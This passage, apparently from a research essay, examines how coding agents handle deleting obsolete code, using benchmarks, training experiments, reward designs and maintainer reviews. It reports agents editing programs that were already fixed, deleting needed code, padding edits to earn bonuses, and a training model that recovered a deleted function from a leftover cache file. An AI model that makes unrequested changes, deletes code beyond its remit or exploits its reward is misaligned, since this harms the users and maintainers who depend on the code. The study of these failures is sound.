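| Model | Erosion, basic | Erosion, anti-slop | Erosion, plan-first | Verbosity, basic | Verbosity, anti-slop | Verbosity, plan-first |
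|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 55% | 46% | 31% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 39% | 33% | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 32% | 21% | 25% |

Both prompts produced much better code from the first step, but the code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the only combination whose code improved between the first step and the last. The prompts raised costs by about 12%. The share of steps at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the plan-first prompt.

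None of the prompts included an instruction to remove code that a new feature had made unnecessary, so this result does not prove that instructions cannot stop old code from piling up. After the first step, the anti-slop prompt included the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages cleanup just when there is something to clean up. The plan-first prompt included a request to refactor at every step, but decay continued there too, so a general request to refactor seems too weak.

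Code can also decay when the model is willing to delete. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 first used a standard library to read the user's options in a few lines. By the eighth step, it had deleted that code and written its own version, with an almost identical pair of branches for each of seven options. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240.

### Training a model on deletions

Training could change what a model does by default, whereas a prompt has to be repeated in every session. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on an in-house 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it once on an ordinary mixture of code and once on the same mixture plus 12,821 deletion examples, which made up about 0.7% of the tokens.

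The researchers built 10,000 of the training examples from single-file deletions that ranged more widely in difficulty than those in CanItDelete. DeepSeek-V3.2 received each file with an instruction and wrote out the edited version, and the researchers kept only the answers that passed their automatic deletion check. The other 2,821 examples involve deletions across at least two Python files. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 made these deletions, and the researchers kept each attempt that passed a test written for that deletion. They excluded all CanItDelete problems from training.

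| Measure | Ordinary mixture | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: success | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: incomplete deletion | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: full removal, invalid edit | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| of which over-deletion | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit (edits on request) | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EditBench (edits on request) | 39.3% | 39.1% |

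Success on CanItDelete doubled from a very low start. Over-deletion also rose, and Ebrahimi and colleagues infer that the model learned to finish deletions but not where to stop. However, its complete deletions were valid somewhat more often. The first version removed the whole target in 19.6% of attempts, and a third of those edits were valid. The version trained with the deletion examples did so in 33.5%, and 41% of those edits were valid. So the model over-deleted more often mainly because it completed more deletions.

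The 5.3-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is the most surprising result, because the tasks there don't ask for deletions. If the two scores came from separate samples of 500 tasks, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 11 points. The measurement is more precise than this because both versions were tested on the same tasks and the scores were averaged over three runs. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and training the same model again can give different results.

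Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that 377 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need a deletion, while the two benchmarks whose scores barely changed are not about deletion. But SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three that involves repairs across a whole project, and the new training data included 2,821 successful agent runs on whole projects. The model may have become better at finding its way around a project and running tests. A fair control would add the same number of other edits by the same two teacher models. A simpler check would be whether the gain came from the 377 tasks that need a deletion or the 123 that do not.

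### A changed habit or a new skill

The pilot shows that training can improve deletion on request. Its CanItDelete score measures explicit deletion tasks, and its training examples also came with instructions. Its SWE-bench score comes from open requests but counts solved bugs, which a model can fix while leaving old code in place.

Researchers would have to measure both explicit and unprompted deletion on the same targets, before and after training, to distinguish a habit from a skill. The figures below are invented.

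| | Deletes when told to | Deletes unprompted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 15% | 37.5% |
| After, if only skill improved | 60% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| After, if only the habit changed | 40% | 30% | 75% |

Unprompted deletion rises when a model gets better at carrying out deletions, because it completes more of those it starts on its own. If only this skill improves, the ratio of unprompted to explicit deletion stays the same. A higher ratio means that the model notices more obsolete code or more often chooses to remove it.

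Repeated attempts would also help show whether the model learned to make edits that it could not make before. The *Composer 2 technical report*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, compares its model's average result with its best result over several attempts. Both improved with training, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model learned new solutions and did not just use its old ones more often. If the 7-billion-parameter model, without the deletion examples, could make most of the newly successful edits at least once in 50 attempts, training would mostly have made it more consistent. If it never made them, it probably learned something new.

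The new ability may also be narrow, because the training examples came from the same process that produced the benchmark. When Zhu and colleagues trained models to make small repairs, copying good answers worked mainly for the kinds of bug in the training data. Reinforcement learning, where the model tries solutions and receives a score, carried over better to other kinds of bug. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on accepted answers, so their model may do less well on deletions unlike its training examples.

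Li and colleagues trained DelScout's models in a more limited deletion skill. They deleted single statements from small programs, ran the tests each time, and trained the models to rank deletions that passed above those that failed. The models don't determine whether to delete anything, because DelScout always attempts a deletion.

### What laboratories reward

Several laboratories create training tasks by deleting code, but they mostly reward the model for restoring it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model earns a reward for writing it again. In one case the deletion was incomplete, and the model found a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache file.

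Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a similar method from Meta. One model both creates bugs and repairs them, sometimes creating them by removing code while keeping the project runnable. This gives the model some practice at deletion, but the aim is to introduce a bug, and the model must then rebuild what is missing. This training raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 10.4 points.

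A laboratory could instead use *RepoClean*'s automatic process for putting old code back to generate training tasks that reward deletion. OpenAI may already do something related. Thillen and colleagues mention that it reports training models on large refactorings, but its evaluation method is not public.

Some training methods reward small edits, which is different from rewarding small programs. *BoostAPR* (2026) subtracts points for large patches. *CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies the characters an edit changes by the lines it changes, after adding one to each, and compares the result with the developer's:

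```
size   = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)
reward = 1 / (1 + α × model's size / developer's size)
```

Suppose the developer deletes seven lines of 40 characters each, for a size of 281 × 8 = 2,248. A model that makes the same deletion earns 0.5 if α is 1. A model that keeps all seven lines and adds a two-line guard totalling 60 characters has a size of 61 × 3 = 183 and earns 0.92. If both edits pass the tests, this part of the reward is higher for Guard-and-Go.

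Rewarding the finished program can also go wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), models rewarded for fast code learned to strip out wrappers and unused parts of interfaces that other programs may rely on. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Cursor rewarded Composer 2.5 for brevity and elegance as well as success. Brevity could mean shorter code or just shorter messages, and neither requires the model to remove existing code.

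A bonus for each deleted line would be easy to exploit. A model trained with one could learn to delete useful comments or error handling that no test covers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a similar problem with a bonus for making several separate edits. The models learned to add pointless edits, such as trivial comments, and had a lower median acceptance rate in evaluation than models trained without the bonus.

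A safer reward would apply to tasks that start from an ordinary bug report. It would check whether the model removed particular obsolete lines, as the deletion-sensitive checks do, and penalise changes elsewhere, as *AiXapply* does. None of these projects describes such a reward for unprompted deletion.

Cursor has another method that could help. When Composer 2.5 makes a local mistake, the trainers insert a short hint at that point, record how it changes the model's next output, and train the model to respond that way without the hint. Cursor has used this for coding style, among other things, but the hint could also be "remove any code that this fix makes unnecessary". The model would then learn to do unprompted what it already does when told. This should work better for GPT-6.1 Sol, which deletes about 70% of *RepoClean*'s old code on request, than for a small model that gets most deletions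 wrong even with an instruction.

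## When leaving code in place is the right choice

Training a model to delete code without being asked is an improvement only if the model deletes the right code. Suppose a shop's program contains a function called "monthly_totals", which the accountant calls from a script on her own computer on the last day of each month. An agent correcting the price of cheese searches the project, finds nothing that uses the function, and deletes it. Every test still passes, so nobody notices the mistake until the accountant's script fails at the end of the month.

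The agent cannot see the accountant's script, but it can allow for the possibility that one exists. If p is the probability that nobody needs the function, deleting it makes sense only when:

```
p × benefit of deleting it > (1 − p) × harm of deleting it wrongly
```

If deleting an unused function saves a future reader ten minutes, and deleting a needed one wastes 200 minutes of somebody's time, the agent should delete the function only if it is more than about 95% sure that nobody needs it. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore leave the function in place. An instruction from the owner to remove old reporting code is good evidence that the function isn't needed, and could make the agent sure enough to delete it. A sensible agent could therefore show a large gap between explicit and unprompted deletion.

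This reasoning applies best to code that does no harm where it is. Keeping the shop's rounding rule does harm, because it still produces the wrong price for pens.

### What tests miss

Hidden users of a function would matter less if tests reliably caught wrong deletions. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a Microsoft study, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these bugs, 507 were deleted statements, and the benchmark's tests caught 78.9% of those deletions. Some of the deletions the tests missed may have been harmless.

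While they work, agents have only the project's existing tests. The tests in the files that agents edited caught only 45.6% of all the planted bugs. Much of the code was new, so tests probably protect older code better.

Unrequested deletions also create extra work for reviewers, who have to check that nobody needs the deleted code. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers preferred small, focused changes and took longer to review large ones.

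### Scope rules in the agent's instructions

Companies that sell coding models sometimes recommend instructions against unrequested cleanup. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, includes a sample instruction that limits changes to those requested or clearly necessary. One line reads, "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." Anthropic offers the sample because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, abstractions and options, but the instruction also discourages removing old code.

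Another sample in the guide tells the model to ask before deleting files and not to discard unfamiliar ones, which may be somebody's unfinished work. It also encourages edits that are easy to undo, and a programmer can easily restore a function deleted from a file under version control. Read carefully, the sample gives a model no reason to keep dead code, though a model might apply the caution about files more widely.

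Anthropic also advises developers who want a model to go "above and beyond" to ask for that explicitly. It provides one sample prompt that makes Claude carry out changes by default and another that makes it wait for a clear request. Developers can therefore make the agent do more or less without being asked.

Developers may ignore these samples, but harnesses also have their own rules in a system prompt, which the user does not normally see. These rules can differ between models in the same harness. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had originally given Claude Code particularly strong guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, projects can add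 rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads at the start of every session.

A request that mentions only a bug may thus reach the model together with a rule against cleanup. The rule lowers the unprompted score but should hardly affect the explicit one, because a deletion the user asked for is within scope. For example, if a model deletes 80% of targets when told to and 50% when not, a scope rule that lowers the 50% to 30% widens the gap from 30 points to 50, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who compares two models in Claude Code could also mistake a difference between their system prompts for a difference in how readily the models delete code.

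*RepoClean*'s clause about avoiding unrelated edits has a similar effect, but at least it is in the published request. Evaluators could deal with hidden rules by publishing everything the model receives and running the open request with and without the scope rules.

### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

Sometimes an agent should leave the code unchanged. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this. Its benchmark, FixedBench, has 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the researchers have already applied the developer's fix. The agent receives the original bug report, as if somebody had forgotten to close it. It may add tests or edit comments and documentation, but any change to the program counts as a failure.

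The fix was easy to find in the main experiment because the project's tests ran without any setup and the latest entry in its history was the fix. The five models still made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, a tendency to change code when no change is needed. A bias towards adding is a tendency to add code when removing some would work as well or better. A model can have either without the other. An agent with an action bias might delete old functions while fixing a bug, which would raise its unprompted deletion score. FixedBench does not separate additions from deletions, so its results are not evidence of a bias towards adding.

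Unrequested fixes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 are some evidence against the idea that models leave old code in place because they avoid all unrequested work. Among the sessions in which it made an unnecessary edit, 87.1% included a fix for something other than the reported bug. (GPT-5.4 labelled the sessions, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 50.) But an agent that can't find the reported bug may look for something else to fix, whereas an agent that has found the bug can fix it and stop.

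The researchers tried four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the program alone.

| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | An instruction to reproduce the bug and then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
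| Abstain or fix | The same, but if the bug is absent, to report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Explicit permission to do nothing helped both models a great deal. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the program alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error.

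Permission to abstain made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to leave already fixed code alone, but had little effect on how often it noticed the fix. According to the session labels, under the "reproduce" prompt it acknowledged in 79.5% of sessions that the bug was already fixed but left the program alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of sessions it acknowledged the fix and edited the program anyway. Under the "abstain or fix" prompt, it acknowledged the fix in 81.0% of sessions and left the program alone in 80.5%. Studies of deletion have not yet made this distinction between what a model notices and what it chooses to do.

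The permission also made agents more likely to leave a program alone when it still needed work. In another 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix written by GPT-5 nano, a weaker model. With only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the "abstain or fix" prompt, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. None of the prompts clearly reduced the share of ordinary bugs that the agents fixed, so the harm seems to be limited to cases where the bug looks fixed. A rule against unrequested cleanup could similarly stop an agent from removing old code that is causing the bug.

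### Undoing a patch block by block

Goel and colleagues looked for unnecessary edits within successful patches. They collected 6,728 patches that 18 models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and split each one into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests.

```
code necessity = code blocks that the tests need / all code blocks in the patch
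```

A block of changes counts as necessary if undoing it makes a test fail. By this measure, agents averaged 0.887 and developers 0.864 on the same tasks, so the code agents write is about as necessary as the code people write. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of its extra edits were tests and documentation.

Under a stricter check, developers score higher than agents on code necessity. For each block that wasn't needed to pass the tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote inputs to see whether undoing the block would change the program's behaviour. The block then counted as needed if it changed that behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Developers' scores rose to 0.970 and agents' to 0.925, so agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

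This check favours developers by design, because it compares blocks that change behaviour with the developer's patch, and the developer's own blocks match it automatically. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed, agents came out 0.8 points ahead. But that version also counts behaviour nobody requested as needed, and 44.6% of the agents' blocks not needed to pass the tests introduced behaviour missing from the developer's version. So the ranking depends largely on whether unrequested behaviour counts as unnecessary.

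These results are consistent with deletion avoidance, because the measure covers only the code that a patch changes. For example, the patch that keeps the shop's rounding rule for everything not sold by weight scores 1, even though the obsolete rule is still there. Undoing the patch makes the cheese test fail, so the whole patch is necessary.

The measure can also penalise good deletions. Suppose an agent removes the rounding rule and, elsewhere in the file, an unused discount function. Undoing the second deletion makes no test fail, so the patch scores only 0.5. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded blocks from the patches that laboratories use to train models. If laboratories used only tests to decide which blocks were unneeded, they would also remove examples of unprompted dead-code removal, and might make models even less likely to do it.

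### Asking agents to check their own patches

The researchers also showed each patch to the model that had written it, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify each code block and drop any it could not justify. By the stricter check, 65.7% of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but they dropped only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks.

Reluctance to delete code without being asked cannot explain the low recall, because the request explicitly calls for removal. The models probably had trouble recognising unneeded code, or too readily justified code they had just written. If the second is true, they might do better on old code written by someone else.

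Dropping the blocks broke 1.8% of the patches that the researchers retested. A riskier, automatic method undid each block as long as the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. On the 2,495 patches where it could run, it found 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved the task. An agent that deletes whatever the visible tests allow will evidently delete a good deal of working code, at least when the code is new.

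These were requested or automatic deletions. It is much less clear how often agents do harm by deleting code on their own initiative. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files without guidance, but gives no rate. None of these studies counts unprompted deletions that broke a program.

### What maintainers reject

METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human-written patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the machine-written patches that passed the tests.

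Maintainers in METR's review could give three reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to fix the bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's standards. METR defines breaking other code as touching unrelated code and causing damage, so that complaint supports leaving unrelated code alone. METR did not count complaints about leftover code, so the review cannot show whether leftover code bothers maintainers more than damage to unrelated code.

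The models in METR's review each had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

The 68% figure also casts doubt on deletion benchmarks. If maintainers reject almost a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, a single developer's patch is an unreliable standard for which lines should be deleted.

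### Scoring both errors

Reporting deletion precision beside recall catches an agent that deletes too much, as does CanItDelete's rule of failing any edit that over-deletes. But all of CanItDelete's tasks require some deletion. On a task where nothing should go, recall has nothing to measure, and precision is undefined for an agent that correctly deletes nothing. These tasks need a separate score:

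```
false deletion rate = tasks where the agent deletes needed code
                      / tasks where it should delete nothing
```

In an invented example, three agents each fix a bug in 200 programs. 100 of the programs contain an obsolete function, and the other 100 contain a similar function that looks unused but that somebody outside the project needs.

| Agent | Obsolete functions deleted | Needed functions deleted | Precision | Precision if needed functions were ten times as common |
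|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 1 | 97% | 75% |
| Moderate | 70 | 5 | 93% | 58% |
| Eager | 95 | 60 | 61% | 14% |

On the original 200 programs, the moderate agent looks almost as safe as the cautious one. In a project with ten times as many needed functions, about 40% of the moderate agent's deletions would be mistakes, even though its false deletion rate would still be 5%. Precision depends on how common obsolete code is in the benchmark, so evaluators should report both precision and the false deletion rate.

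The best agent depends on how much time each error wastes. If a correct deletion saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 200, the cautious agent saves 100 minutes overall and the moderate agent loses 300. If a wrong deletion wastes only 50 minutes, the moderate agent saves 450 minutes and the cautious agent saves 250. The eager agent does badly in both cases.

*RepoClean* could supply tasks where the agent should delete nothing. Evaluators would only need to skip restoring the old code and give agents the same two requests. The cleanup request would then wrongly state that old code had returned, much as a FixedBench report describes a bug that no longer exists. Evaluators would have to check any deletions, because a project may already contain other dead code. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and an agent asked to find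 obsolete code may well do the same. A few tasks with only part of the old code removed would catch agents that stop too early.

Evaluators could also give an agent credit for telling the user about old code. If the request is about the price of cheese, an agent might leave "monthly_totals" alone and mention in its summary that the function appears to be unused. The shop's owner can then ask the accountant about it. In a plain deletion rate, this counts the same as not noticing the function, so evaluators should record it as a separate outcome.
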